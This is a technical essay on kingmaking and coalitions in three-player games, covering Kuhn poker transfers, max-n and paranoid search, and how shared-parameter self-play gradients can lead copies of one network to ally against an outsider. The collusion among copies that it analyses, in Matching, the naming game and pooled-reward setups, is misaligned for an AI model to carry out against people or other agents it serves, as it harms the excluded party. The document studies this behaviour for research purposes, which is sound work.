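There are 24 possible deals, each with probability k = 1/24, and the average payoffs are

u₁ = −k(½ + b),  u₂ = −k/2,  u₃ = k(1 + b)

Player 2's payoff doesn't contain b. At the two ends of the range, the payoffs in chips per hand are:

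| | b = 0 | b = ¼ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −1/48 ≈ −0.021 | −1/32 ≈ −0.031 | −1/96 |
| Player 2 | −1/48 ≈ −0.021 | −1/48 ≈ −0.021 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 1/24 ≈ 0.042 | 5/96 ≈ 0.052 | +1/96 |

So Player 2 can move up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from Player 1 to Player 3. Moving the full 1/96 increases Player 1's losses by half and Player 3's winnings by a quarter.

To see why this costs Player 2 nothing, suppose it holds the 1 and bets. The others can hold two of the remaining cards in six ways. In four of them somebody has the 4 and calls, and Player 2 loses 2 chips. If Player 1 has the 2 and Player 3 has the 3, both fold, and Player 2 wins 2. If Player 1 has the 3 and Player 3 has the 2, Player 1 calls half the time, so Player 2 wins 2 or loses 2 and averages zero:

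(2 + 0 − 2 − 2 − 2 − 2)/6 = −1

If Player 2 checks instead, it loses the chip it put in at the start, so its payoff is also −1. Either way, the same sum gives −1 for the 2 and 13/6 for the 4.

Szafron and colleagues put the transfer down to the uncertainty that Player 2 creates by betting weak cards. The individual deals suggest something more specific. When Player 2 checks with the 4, Player 3 sometimes bluffs with the 2 and loses an extra chip. When Player 2 bets with the 4, Player 1 sometimes calls with the 3, and the extra chip comes from Player 1 instead. Player 2 wins the same amount on average. Bets with weak cards actually work in Player 1's favour, but Player 2 bets the 4 four times as often as it bets either weak card. Adding up Player 1's gains and losses over the six deals for each card that Player 2 might hold gives

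2b (from the 1) + b (from the 2) − 4b (from the 4) = −b

and dividing by the 24 deals gives the −b/24 in Player 1's payoff.

Two-player Kuhn poker also has an equilibrium family with one free parameter, which sets how often the first player bets the best card, but changing it affects neither player's payoff. In the three-player game, Player 2 can vary b to change the other players' payoffs without changing its own payoff. Player 1 can't counter this by switching to another strategy in the family, because it has no free parameters that affect the payoffs. Player 2's own payoff doesn't determine which value of b a training run settles on.

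The freedom also depends on what Player 3 does. In another branch of the family, Player 3 bluffs with the 1 instead of the 2, and Player 2 can call some bets with the 2. If Player 2 plays its part in that branch, with the maximum transfer, while Player 3 keeps bluffing with the 2, Player 3 still gets 5/96. But the extra 1/96 now comes out of Player 2's own payoff, which falls to −1/32, while Player 1 loses only 1/48. Player 2 can avoid this loss by betting the 1 and the 2 equally often, as in the branch described above. That guarantees it −1/48 as long as the others play strategies from the family.

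### From a free favour to an alliance

In Gifting, the first player to give away a chip put itself at risk. A kingmaker risks nothing by choosing who wins, so two players who can recognise each other could trade such favours without needing mutual trust.

Suppose A, B and C play three-player Kuhn poker in random seats, and A and B help each other whenever doing so doesn't lower their own payoff. When A has the second seat, it uses b = ¼ if C is first and B is third, and b = 0 if B is first. B does the same for A. C always uses b = 0. Averaged over the six equally likely seating orders, A and B each gain 1/576 of a chip per hand, and C loses 1/288. Each favour is kingmaking that leaves the helper's own payoff unchanged, but over many hands the favours form a coalition that earns A and B more than the equal share of 0.

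C can't do much about it. When C has the second seat, it can take from A or B, but whatever it takes from one goes to the other. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, finds the same in a shorter version of the game, in which only the last player may bet. If the pot is five times the size of a bet, the last player can move profit between the other two, without changing its own, by changing how often it bluffs. The player who loses by this can call more often with the second-best card at no loss to itself. That takes money from the bluffer, but all of it goes to the bluffer's ally.

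### A freedom that depends on the size of the pot

Szafron and colleagues stress that the transfer arises "naturally and unintentionally" in Kuhn poker, whereas Chen and Ankenman built an earlier textbook example to show it. The result depends on each of the three players anteing one chip, although that is an obvious choice and nobody designed Kuhn poker for this purpose.

Billingham (2017), in *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker*, solved the game for every pot size from 2 upwards, measured in bets, under the extra rule that a player holding the lowest card must always check or fold. He found three pot sizes at which one player can move profit between the others for free:

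| Pot size | Who chooses | Between whom | Largest transfer per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Player 2 | Players 1 and 3 | 1/96 |
| 3½ | Player 2 | Players 1 and 3 | 1/432 |
| 5 | Player 1 | Players 2 and 3 | 1/120 |

At a pot of 3, the payoffs cover the same range as in the full game. At other pot sizes the game sometimes has several separate equilibria, but a player can't move gradually from one to another without lowering its own payoff.

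A pot size of 3 is a threshold. With a smaller pot, Player 2 never bets at equilibrium, and with a larger one it bets at a definite rate. At 3, betting and checking are equally good for Player 2, so a range of betting rates is possible. Billingham (2018), in *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, found numerically that the full four-card game has a range of payoffs at only four pot sizes, including 3.

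In the shorter game, such freedom also exists away from thresholds, at every pot size from about 6.77 upwards. Billingham shows that at these sizes Player 1 can call some bets with the second-lowest card, which moves profit from Player 2 to Player 3, provided that Player 3 bluffs only with the lowest card.

### Ties in game-playing programs

Programs that search ahead in games with many players have to decide what a seat will do when two moves are equally good for it. The standard search method is max-n, from Luckhardt and Irani's *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games* (1986). Each final position has a list of payoffs, one for each player. Working back from these, max-n assumes that the player to move picks the option with the highest payoff for itself, and passes that option's whole list up the tree. Luckhardt and Irani proved that this finds an equilibrium. If there's a tie, they say,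 "it does not matter which move is selected", since every choice leads to an equilibrium.

That's right if the goal is to find some equilibrium, but the tie can matter a great deal to the other players. (In their own example, a version of the matchstick game Nim, they average the payoffs of tied moves.) Sturtevant and Bowling illustrate the problem with a small tree in which Player 1 picks one of three moves and Player 2 then picks between two outcomes. The numbers are the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3:

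| Player 1's move | Player 2 then chooses between | What max-n predicts for Player 1 | Worst case for Player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 3, 5) or (6, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | (6, 4, 0) or (3, 5, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| Right | (6, 4, 0) or (1, 4, 5) | 6 | 1 |

If Player 1 goes right, Player 2 gets 4 whatever it does, and its choice decides whether Player 1 gets 6 or 1. Programs traditionally break ties in favour of the option they examine first, which here gives Player 1 the 6, so max-n chooses right for Player 1. If the real Player 2 breaks ties the other way, Player 1 gets 1 and would have done better in the middle. One player's tie-breaking rule can therefore change which earlier move is best for another player. Programs that share a rule will predict one another's tie-breaks correctly, but they may mispredict other players.

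Sturtevant and Bowling's remedy, soft-max-n, keeps every outcome that the player to move might reasonably choose and passes the whole set up the tree. Player 1 then sees that moving right could give it 6 or 1. It will still move right if it goes by the average, 3½, but will choose the middle if it goes by the worst case.

The idea was tested on a three-player version of Spades in which players could see all the cards. Players bid on how many tricks they will take and score well if they meet their bid. Some of the test programs tried to avoid taking extra tricks, which is generally the better strategy, and others took as many tricks as they could. Programs that avoided extra tricks won 59% of games against the others when they correctly assumed that their opponents took as many as possible, but only 44% when they assumed that their opponents avoided extras too (50% would mean the two types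 were equally good). They won 53.5% when they used soft-max-n and assumed only that opponents wanted to make their bid.

A more drastic approach, which Sturtevant and Korf (2000) call "paranoid" in *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games*, is to assume that all the other players are allied against the searcher. This turns the game into a two-player game, in which two moves that are equally good for the searcher are also equally good for its single imagined opponent. In the small tree, a paranoid Player 1 would choose the middle and be sure of 3. The assumption also makes the search much smaller. In the three-player card game Sergeant Major, the two-player version examined about a third as many positions as their best multi-player method, and further refinements cut that number by another factor of 12.

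As Sturtevant and Bowling note, paranoid search assumes that opponents will coordinate perfectly and give up any amount of their own score to harm the searching player. This assumption is pessimistic, but in matches between the two methods, paranoid search beat max-n by a wide margin in Chinese checkers and by a smaller one in Hearts, and the two were about equal in Spades. Paranoid search also gives a kingmaker no guidance. In the three-way duel, a paranoid first shooter would see a payoff of 0 for either target and would still have to pick one.

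### What game designers do about it

Board-game designers have tried to remove the kingmaker's choice by changing the rules. Duncan's *Mitigating Non-Strategic Coalitions* reviews several of these attempts and adds the term "princemaking" for when a player who is certain to win decides who comes second.

One known remedy is the Stop-Next rule, which requires players to stop the next player from winning immediately if they can. Yavalath, a game in which players try to make a line of four pieces, uses it when there are three players. In Duncan's example, White and Red each threaten to win, and Black, whose turn it is, can't win. Black must block Red, who moves next, so White wins. Without the rule, Black could have chosen which of them won.

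Other players can exploit Stop-Next because it makes the kingmaker's choice predictable. In Chromatix, players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and a white stone counts for both Pink and Grey. Duncan describes a position in which Pink and Maroon are each one move from winning and Grey is about to play. The rule forces Grey to block Maroon, and the only blocking move completes Pink's connection. Applied literally to the three-way duel, Stop-Next would make A shoot B, so C would always win, as happens when players habitually aim left.

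Stop-Next also still allows a player to set up the next player for a win two turns later, or to let the third player win first. And if second place is worth something, the rule can force players to hurt themselves. Duncan shows a position in the territory game Alaric in which White could finish second by letting Red win, but Stop-Next requires a different move, after which Black takes everything and White ties with Red for last. With two other players, he worked out a more general rule that makes an exception when blocking would let the third player win at once and leave the blocker with a worse rank. This version requires players to look two moves ahead, and it still misses cases in which the harm comes later.

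Around 1950, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that a player who can't win should "hurt the player who has hurt you the most". Duncan thinks this works better as etiquette than as a rule, because players may disagree about who did the most harm or which move hurts that person.

One remedy for princemaking is to freeze a player who is sure to win while the other two fight for second place. Another is to stop the game as soon as the winner is certain and not rank the rest. Designers can also give trailing players extra moves, as in Feedback Morro, where the third-place player puts down three stones per turn and the leader only one. This makes hopeless positions less common but takes away some of the leader's advantage. Hidden scores, as in the board game Puerto Rico, have a similar effect, because a player who doesn't know that it has lost still has a reason to play for itself.

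Ranking the losers gives only some kingmakers a reason to prefer one choice. If the gladiators cared about finishing second, the one with strength 4 would attack 3 rather than 5, since he would survive the first fight. But 5 survives the first fight and 3 dies in it whichever opponent they pick, so both could still choose the winner without changing their own placing.

### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

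In a large game with finely graded payoffs, two actions will rarely have exactly the same value. Kuhn poker supports this objection, since a small change in the pot usually removes the kingmaker's freedom to choose. Billingham's results for bigger decks also support it. With nine cards, the game can have up to 24 equilibria at one pot size, but their payoffs get closer together as the deck grows to 26 cards, so it matters less which one the players reach.

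But an action doesn't have to cost exactly nothing to cost almost nothing. Suppose that in Billingham's simplified game the pot is 3.1 instead of 3, while players 1 and 3 keep playing as they would at 3. His payoff formulas give the effect if Player 2 switches from never betting to betting the best card half the time and the second-lowest card a quarter of the time:

Δu₁ = −0.2625/24 ≈ −0.0109

Δu₂ = +0.0375/24 ≈ +0.0016

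Δu₃ = +0.2250/24 ≈ +0.0094

Player 2 now has a reason to bet, but Player 1 loses seven times as much as Player 2 gains. Player 2 could protect Player 1 by giving up less than 0.002 chips per hand. A learner might not notice the difference, because results in this game typically swing by about 1.5 chips from hand to hand, and the random error in an average shrinks to 0.0016 only after close to a million hands. Until then, Player 2's choice can depend on something other than its own payoff.

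In two-player games, programs usually play better with more precise estimates of how good a position is. Sturtevant and Bowling argue that with more players, a very precise model of what opponents want is more likely to be wrong, so it's safer to assume that opponents are indifferent between outcomes of similar value.

Winner-take-all scoring is a bigger problem for the objection because its ties don't depend on a coincidence of numbers. A player who can no longer win scores 0 whatever it does, however large the game is. In the Gifting experiments, the third learner's choices fluctuated at random once the other two had an alliance it couldn't stop. Duncan adds that hidden information and chance make kingmaking harder, so the problem is worst in abstract strategy games, where the kingmaker can see the whole position and knows exactly what its move will do.

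Chance can make a trailing player slightly prefer attacking one leader over the other, but its choice may still largely decide which of them wins. Suppose the trailing player has a 1% chance of winning if it attacks one leader and a 0.9% chance if it attacks the other, and that whichever leader it leaves alone wins about two games out of three. The choice changes its own chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point and each leader's by more than thirty points.

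## What shared parameters change

When separate learners play Gifting, one can change how it plays while the others stay as they are. If a single network plays all three seats, an update that makes it more willing to give away chips makes all three copies more willing at once. A copy that learns to give therefore also gets partners that give, but whether this solves the problem of trust depends on which payoffs the training step credits to which actions.

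### The gradient for one network in every seat

*Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) illustrates the issue in a footnote with the function f(x, y) = xy². At x = y = 1, raising x alone increases f at a rate of 1, and raising y alone increases it at a rate of 2. If x and y are the same variable, f is x³ and the rate is 3, the sum of the two.

The same thing happens with a shared policy. Write uᵢ(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) for seat i's average payoff when seat 1 plays with parameters θ₁, seat 2 with θ₂ and seat 3 with θ₃. In self-play all three are the same θ, so a change in θ affects seat 1's payoff in three ways:

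du₁/dθ = ∂u₁/∂θ₁ + ∂u₁/∂θ₂ + ∂u₁/∂θ₃

The first term is the effect of seat 1's own actions while the other copies stay fixed. The second and third terms are the effects of the other copies' actions on seat 1.

Policy-gradient methods estimate these terms from finished games:

∂uᵢ/∂θⱼ = average of [Rᵢ × sum of ∇log π(a) over seat j's actions a]

Rᵢ is seat i's payoff in the game, and ∇log π(a) is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely. To estimate ∂u₁/∂θ₁, the program credits seat 1's actions with seat 1's payoff, but to estimate ∂u₁/∂θ₂, it would have to credit seat 2's actions with that same payoff.

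Ordinary self-play never does the latter. It credits each seat's actions with that seat's payoff only, which is the own-seat update:

g_own = ∂u₁/∂θ₁ + ∂u₂/∂θ₂ + ∂u₃/∂θ₃

The joint update credits every copy's actions with the summed payoff of all the copies, so it adds up all nine terms ∂uᵢ/∂θⱼ. At a table with nothing but copies, the payoffs always add up to C, and for each seat j

∂u₁/∂θⱼ + ∂u₂/∂θⱼ + ∂u₃/∂θⱼ = ∂C/∂θⱼ = 0

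The nine terms therefore add up to zero, and a joint update at a full table of copies does nothing.

Take Matching, where each player gets ⅓ if all agree, and otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each. Suppose all three copies pick 1 with probability q. A copy that picks 1 gets q²/3 + q(1 − q) on average, and one that picks 0 gets (1 − q)²/3 + q(1 − q). The difference, (2q − 1)/3, is the own-seat derivative for each copy. At q = 0.8 the nine terms are:

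| Whose probability of picking 1 goes up | Effect on seat 1 | Effect on seat 2 | Effect on seat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Seat 2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Seat 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Each row sums to zero because the total payoff is fixed. The own-seat update adds only the diagonal entries, which gives 0.6, so training raises q until the policy always picks 1. If q started below ½, the policy would end up always picking 0. Each copy's average payoff is ⅓ at every value of q, so the policy can change completely without changing the average score.

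### How training programs avoid the cancellation

Martin and Sandholm point out that if the two players in a zero-sum game share parameters and the program differentiates both payoffs with respect to them, the parameters won't move. Their solution is to copy the parameters. On each step the program picks a player at random, lets that player use the copy while everyone else uses the original, and differentiates that player's payoff with respect to the copy only. They applied this to games with infinitely many players, where keeping separate parameters for each player is impossible, and the amount a player could gain by deviating alone fell towards zero over training.

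*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the common way of training a shared policy, which collects the experience of all n agents and treats each agent's observations, actions and rewards as a separate sequence. It proves that the resulting training step is, on average, the one that would improve the payoff of a single randomly chosen agent while all the others keep the current policy. Using every agent's experience makes the estimate of this step less noisy but doesn't change its average.

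*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on hundreds of two-player zero-sum game variants written by another model. Each seat in turn is the learner, and its opponent is a copy of the current policy "through which no gradient is taken". The paper defines the objective separately for each seat because the payoff averaged over both seats is always zero.

Training can also accidentally cancel its own gradient. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, study a setting where the model reads a payoff matrix and writes a strategy for each player in a single response. If the program scores that response once as the row player, with reward r, and once as the column player, with reward −r, and normalises both rewards in the same group, the two contributions to the gradient cancel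 exactly in every sample. Nie and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the model for how close its pair of strategies was to an equilibrium. Their cancellation theorem doesn't apply to ordinary self-play, where the two seats produce different actions, but it shows how the gradient can vanish when one output receives credit for every player's payoff.

### One policy isn't three separate learners

Even with the own-seat update, a shared policy can end up somewhere that separate learners wouldn't. In Odd One Out, three separate learners drift apart until two of them share an action and lose every round to the third. Three copies of one policy can't drift apart, because they all pick 0 with the same probability q. Their own-seat derivative is ⅔(1 − 2q), which is positive when q is below ½ and negative when it is above, so small own-seat updates take the policy to q = ½, and each copy gets an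 equal share.

Vadori and colleagues describe a possible endpoint of such training, a shared equilibrium, in which a randomly chosen agent can't do better on average by changing its policy while all the others keep theirs. They compare it to a contest in which two people submit chess programs without knowing which colour each will play, so each program has to be good at both. Their proof that self-play reaches a shared equilibrium needs a condition they call extended transitivity. Roughly, the game must have some measure of skill that goes up whenever a policy finds a worthwhile improvement against copies of itself.

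Matching meets this condition if skill is the distance of q from ½, since every improvement takes the policy further from the coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that self-play will settle, but does not determine which of 0 and 1 it settles on, because both are equally far from ½. Odd One Out doesn't meet the condition. If everyone always picks 0, a single copy gains by always picking 1, and the reverse holds if everyone always picks 1. Skill would have to rise on the switch from 0 to 1 and again on the switch back, which is impossible. Small steps still lead to the coin flip, but a learner that jumped to the best reply each time would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

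### Two copies and an outsider

At a mixed table, the copies' summed payoff is no longer fixed. If two copies sit with one outsider, who gets u_out, the copies' total is

u₁ + u₂ = C − u_out

In a constant-sum game, raising the copies' total lowers the outsider's payoff by the same amount. A joint update rewards the copies for anything that does this, including one copy helping the other at its own expense, as long as the helper loses less than the other gains. An own-seat update gives a copy no credit for what its partner gains.

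Suppose the outsider in Matching always picks 0 and the two copies pick 1 with probabilities x and y. The first copy's average payoff is

u₁ = (1 − x)(1 − y)/3 + y/2

and its own-seat derivative is

∂u₁/∂x = −(1 − y)/3

This is the same as for two separate learners, so both probabilities fall to 0 and the alliance unravels again.

The effect of the partner's action is

∂u₁/∂y = ½ − (1 − x)/3

which is always positive. If the copies can't tell their seats apart, then x = y = q, and each copy's payoff is

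(1 − q)²/3 + q/2

The derivative of this is (4q − 1)/6, the sum of the own-seat and partner terms:

| q | Own-seat term | Partner term | Sum | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.333 | +0.167 | −0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | −0.300 | +0.200 | −0.100 | 0.320 |
| 0.25 | −0.250 | +0.250 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | −0.167 | +0.333 | +0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | −0.033 | +0.467 | +0.433 | 0.453 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.500 | +0.500 | 0.500 |

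If the copies start out picking 1 more than ¼ of the time, joint updates lead both to always pick 1, which gives them ½ each and the outsider nothing. If they start below ¼, joint updates lead both to always pick 0, and all three players split the payoff. A new network that picks each action about half the time would therefore reach the alliance with joint updates but not with own-seat updates. A policy that has already learned to pick 0 would not reach it with either, because picking 1 usually loses the round to the other two players when the partner rarely picks 1.

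Some designs fall between the two. Suppose each copy's reward is its own payoff plus w times its partner's. The derivative at x = y = q is then −(1 − q)/3 + w(1 + 2q)/6, which is positive when

q > (2 − w)/(2 + 2w)

The threshold is ¼ at w = 1, ½ at w = ½, and 0.7 at w = ¼. As w approaches 0, the threshold approaches 1, so the copies would have to start out allied.

The two-player experiment in *Best Response Shaping* (2024) fits this analysis. The paper trains an agent against an opponent that learns the best reply to it, and adds a self-play term that differentiates the agent's payoff through both copies. It proves that in a symmetric game this term is equivalent to self-play with shared rewards, which is the joint update. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins and can take each other's, agents trained with the term averaged 0.33 against themselves, close to the 0.34 that two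 players who always cooperate would get. Without the term, the agents learned to exploit their opponents and didn't cooperate with themselves. The joint update can help two copies in the Coin Game because the game isn't constant-sum, so both players can gain by cooperating. In a constant-sum game, copies can raise their total payoff only at the expense of a player who isn't a copy.

Training can also reward a coalition if the developers pool the rewards of only some seats. Suppose three copies play for a fixed total C, and training credits seats 1 and 2 with u₁ + u₂. That sum equals C − u₃, so training rewards those two copies for ganging up on the third. Baker's randomly drawn teams worked in much the same way, although his games didn't have a fixed total.

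### When the network knows its seat

Many shared policies also receive a description of the seat they are playing. Vadori and colleagues give the network each agent's type, which can be just the agent's number. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model plays both sides of three two-player games, and the prompt specifies its side. One network can then play differently in each seat, and its copies can behave almost like separate learners.

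This can matter a lot in the naming game, where two players who name each other gain at the third's expense. Suppose first that the copies don't know their seat numbers and each names the player on its left with probability q. The derivative of a copy's expected payoff with respect to its own q, with the other copies' q held fixed, is ½(1 − 2q), so training settles at q = ½. Couples still form by chance in three rounds out of four, and every pair is equally likely.

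Now let the network set a separate probability for each seat. For the player in seat i the derivative becomes ½(1 − qL − qR), where qL and qR are the probabilities with which the players on its left and right name their own left-hand neighbours. Say seat 2 is on the left of seat 1, seat 3 is on the left of seat 2, and the probabilities start at q₁ = 0.6, q₂ = 0.4 and q₃ = 0.5:

seat 1: ½(1 − 0.4 − 0.5) = +0.05

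seat 2: ½(1 − 0.5 − 0.6) = −0.05

seat 3: ½(1 − 0.6 − 0.4) = 0

Seats 1 and 2 name each other more and more often. q₁ and q₂ still add up to 1, so seat 3's derivative stays at zero and its play doesn't change. Training ends with seats 1 and 2 always naming each other and seat 3 losing 1 every round.

The own-seat update can produce a lasting alliance between copies when neither partner has to take a risk. Each seat's update is based only on that seat's own payoff, and an initial difference determines which player is left out. The alliance depends on the seats rather than on the players being copies, so an outsider in seat 2 would get the same favour from the copy in seat 1.

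Seat numbers can also help a joint update. In Odd One Out with an outsider who always picks 0, two copies that can't tell their seats apart do best by picking 0 three quarters of the time, for ⅜ each. If they know their seats, one can always pick 0 while the other always picks 1 and wins the whole payoff, so together they get 1 instead of ¾. Let m and n be the two copies' probabilities of picking 0. Their total payoff is m + n − 4mn/3, and at m = n = ¾ even a slight difference between m and n grows under a joint update until one copy always picks 0 and the other always picks 1. With random seating, each copy averages ½, the same as they would get by taking turns.

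In Matching, the alliance would fail under an own-seat update even if the copies knew their seats, because each copy's derivative is negative whenever the other's probability is below 1.

### Favours that cost the helper nothing

In three-player Kuhn poker, Player 2 can shift chips from Player 1 to Player 3 by raising its betting rate b from 0 towards ¼. Its own payoff doesn't change, so its own-seat derivative with respect to b is zero. The own-seat update has no term for b's effect on the other players, so other features of training must determine b. This is a deduction from the payoffs in this one game, and no one has measured it in a training run.

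One of these features is the starting point. Because the derivative is zero, b has no tendency to move from wherever it is when the other players reach their part of the equilibrium. In practice it will wander a little, because the derivative is zero only on average, and the estimate from any batch of hands will be positive or negative depending on the cards.

Regularisation can also decide it. Many training programs add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions random, so that the policy goes on exploring. Hughes and colleagues attribute the random choices of the losing third player in Gifting to such a bonus. In Kuhn poker, as long as the other two play their parts, Player 2 gets the same payoff from betting as from checking with the 1, the 2 and the 4 separately. If it bets these cards with probabilities r, s and t, the effect on the others, compared with never betting, is

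Δu₁ = (2r + s − t)/24,  Δu₃ = −(2r + s − t)/24

An entropy bonus would push all three probabilities towards ½. At ½, Player 1 would gain 1/24 of a chip per hand at Player 3's expense, which is four times the largest transfer in the equilibrium family and in the opposite direction. The other seats would then start to adapt, so training wouldn't necessarily end there. But the bonus can still determine which of the other players profits, even though it has no term for them.

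Updates for other seats matter too, since they change the same parameters. Let p₂ be one of Player 2's probabilities, and pⱼ a probability of the player in seat j, with derivative ∂uⱼ/∂pⱼ. To a first approximation, one own-seat update changes p₂ in proportion to

K₂₁ ∂u₁/∂p₁ + K₂₂ ∂u₂/∂p₂ + K₂₃ ∂u₃/∂p₃

where K₂ⱼ measures how far the parameters that set p₂ also set pⱼ. (Each seat has several probabilities, and each adds a term like these.) With a separate network for each seat, K₂₁ and K₂₃ are zero, and if Player 2 is indifferent, nothing in the sum is left. With one network they usually aren't zero. Player 3, for instance, should always bet the 4 after two checks. A network that learns this will probably also become more likely to bet the 4 as Player 2, which takes money from Player 1. Player 2 would then be helping Player 3 because of a habit learned in Player 3's seat.

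A joint update could remove the indifference, but only if the network knows where the outsider is. If Players 2 and 3 are copies and Player 1 is an outsider, the copies' total is

u₂ + u₃ = (½ + b)/24

which is highest at b = ¼. If Players 1 and 2 are copies and Player 3 is the outsider, the total is

u₁ + u₂ = −(1 + b)/24

which is highest at b = 0. When the outsider is equally likely to be in either seat and the network can't tell which, the two effects cancel and b again has a derivative of zero. Matching was different because the alliance there only required both copies to pick 1, and neither had to work out which of the others was its partner.

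### Baselines for each seat

SPIRAL is a useful check on this argument because Liu and colleagues write out their update in full. They train one model on TicTacToe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. They use the own-seat update, so the model's actions as player 0 get player 0's final payoff as credit, and its actions as player 1 get player 1's payoff, which is the negative of player 0's.

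Policy-gradient estimates are noisy, and programs reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the payoff to expect, so that only better-than-expected results make an action more likely. Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline b for each game and each seat, because the seats aren't equally good. Moving first is an advantage in TicTacToe, for example. After each game the program updates the baseline and computes the credit A for that seat's actions from its payoff R:

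b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

The new baseline b already includes a little of R, but this only scales the credit, because A equals α times the difference between R and the old baseline.

Without the baselines, the model's written reasoning before it acted shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within the first 100 or 200 training steps (the paper gives both figures), and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the average rose from 40% to 47%.

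Using a separate baseline for each seat doesn't turn an own-seat update into a joint one, or the reverse. Li and colleagues note that subtracting any quantity that doesn't depend on the learner's actions leaves the average gradient unchanged. Their baseline combines other games in the batch, played from the same seat of the same game, with a prediction based on the rules, board size and seat.

The condition about the learner's actions matters at a mixed table. If a program subtracts the average payoff of the two copies in the same game from each copy's payoff, the first copy's credit becomes (R₁ − R₂)/2, which rewards it for beating its partner. In Matching with an outsider on 0, u₁ − u₂ = (y − x)/2, so the derivative of the first copy's credit with respect to x is −¼ whatever the partner does, and the copies abandon the alliance even if they start at q = 0.99.

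With three players, baselines for each seat also absorb any lasting favour one player shows another. If Player 2 in Kuhn poker moves from b = 0 to b = ¼, Player 3's baseline rises by the amount transferred and Player 1's falls by the same amount. The transfer then counts as part of their expected payoffs. SPIRAL and GameSmith train only on two-player games, where no seat can move payoff between two others.

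### Opponents from earlier checkpoints

Many self-play programs also train the current policy against frozen copies from earlier in training. When the learner holds one seat and frozen copies hold the others, the terms for the other seats' actions drop out, so the learner still gets an own-seat update. Pluribus also made own-seat updates, because it updated its strategy for one seat at a time.

Training against old checkpoints instead of current copies changes the play that the learner responds to. In three-player Matching, a copy that picks 1 with probability 0.6 has a derivative of +0.067 against two current copies, so it moves towards 1. Against two frozen copies that always pick 0, the derivative is −⅓, so the learner moves towards 0 five times as fast. The final policy can therefore depend on how many old checkpoints the program uses and which ones. In his thesis, *Opponent Awareness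 at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack*, Hernandez (2022) reports that the sequence of opponents greatly affects learning even in two-player zero-sum games.

If two seats hold the current policy and the third holds a frozen earlier one, the table is mixed, even though all three players come from the same training run. Pooling the two current copies' rewards would train them to gang up on the frozen one. In Matching, they could go from ⅓ each to ½ each by agreeing on the number it doesn't pick. A developer who measured progress by scores against old checkpoints might mistake this for greater skill. However, if the checkpoint always picks 0, copies that have only recently moved on from it will mostly pick 0 too, and when their probability q of picking the other number is below ¼, even a joint update returns them to always picking 0.

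Liu and colleagues also trained their model against fixed opponents other than copies of itself. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, its win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. Throughout self-play training, the model won between 50% and 53% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. They interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the model was learning to exploit a fixed opponent, since reasoning scores improved more with self-play. In games with three or more players, the copies could also ally against a fixed opponent, but only if training pooled their rewards or each copy benefited individually from the alliance.

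The usual measure of success in multiplayer self-play has the same limitation as the own-seat update. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies zero-sum games with any number of players and evaluates a set of policies by how much each player could gain by deviating alone. By that measure, the Kuhn equilibria are all equally good, whatever value of b Player 2 uses.

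## Habits shared by copies that cost outsiders

An own-seat update credits each copy only with its own payoff, so it can't reward copies for helping each other. An outsider playing against copies can still do as badly as it would against an alliance. In the voting game, where the odd one out loses 1 and the other two get ½ each, this happens whenever self-play has settled on one number and the outsider is used to playing the other.

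### How self-play settles on a number

If each of the other two players picks 1 with probability p, picking 1 earns 2p − 1 more on average than picking 0. This is the difference found earlier for Matching, scaled up to the voting game's payoffs, so self-play again converges to always picking 1 if p starts above ½ and to always picking 0 if p starts below ½.

Three copies with either habit get 0 each. If an outsider with the other habit replaces one of them, it loses 1 every round and each remaining copy gains ½, as a coalition of two would. Neither copy gives anything up for the other, since each faces two players who disagree and would get ½ with either number. Each copy's habit only makes the outsider lose instead of the other copy, so this is kingmaking without any preference for a particular winner.

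Researchers call such a habit a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to play that works only with others who follow it. Nothing in the voting game favours 0 or 1, so two separate training runs will learn different conventions about half the time. An outsider from another run therefore loses ½ per round on average, and the copies gain ¼ each.

Two players who can see a coin toss hidden from the third can hold the third to the same average payoff by both picking whatever the coin shows. The accidents of a training run also give copies a shared choice, but training fixes that choice once, before the first game. An outsider can learn it by watching a round or two, but could not predict a new coin toss every round.

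### When a player can count on an equal share

Ge and colleagues ask when a player can secure at least an equal share over a long series of games. They prove that it can do so, up to a small error, in any symmetric constant-sum game if two conditions hold. If either condition fails, there are games in which no strategy can secure an equal share. The conditions are:

- All the opponents use the same strategy.
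- That strategy changes slowly or not at all, and the player studies it.

If both hold, the player can average an equal share by imitating the others, because the game is symmetric and everyone then plays the same strategy. The best reply to the others' strategy does at least as well. The player can't count on more than an equal share, because every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, and nobody can beat an equal share against it.

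In some games, opponents who play differently from each other can defeat any player, even with fixed strategies. In the minority game, the odd one out wins 1 and the others lose ½ each. If one opponent always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the third player matches one of them whatever it does and loses ½ every round. The opponents don't need a shared random signal to do this. In the voting game, by contrast, one of the two numbers earns at least 0 on average against any two opponents who use fixed strategies and choose independently.

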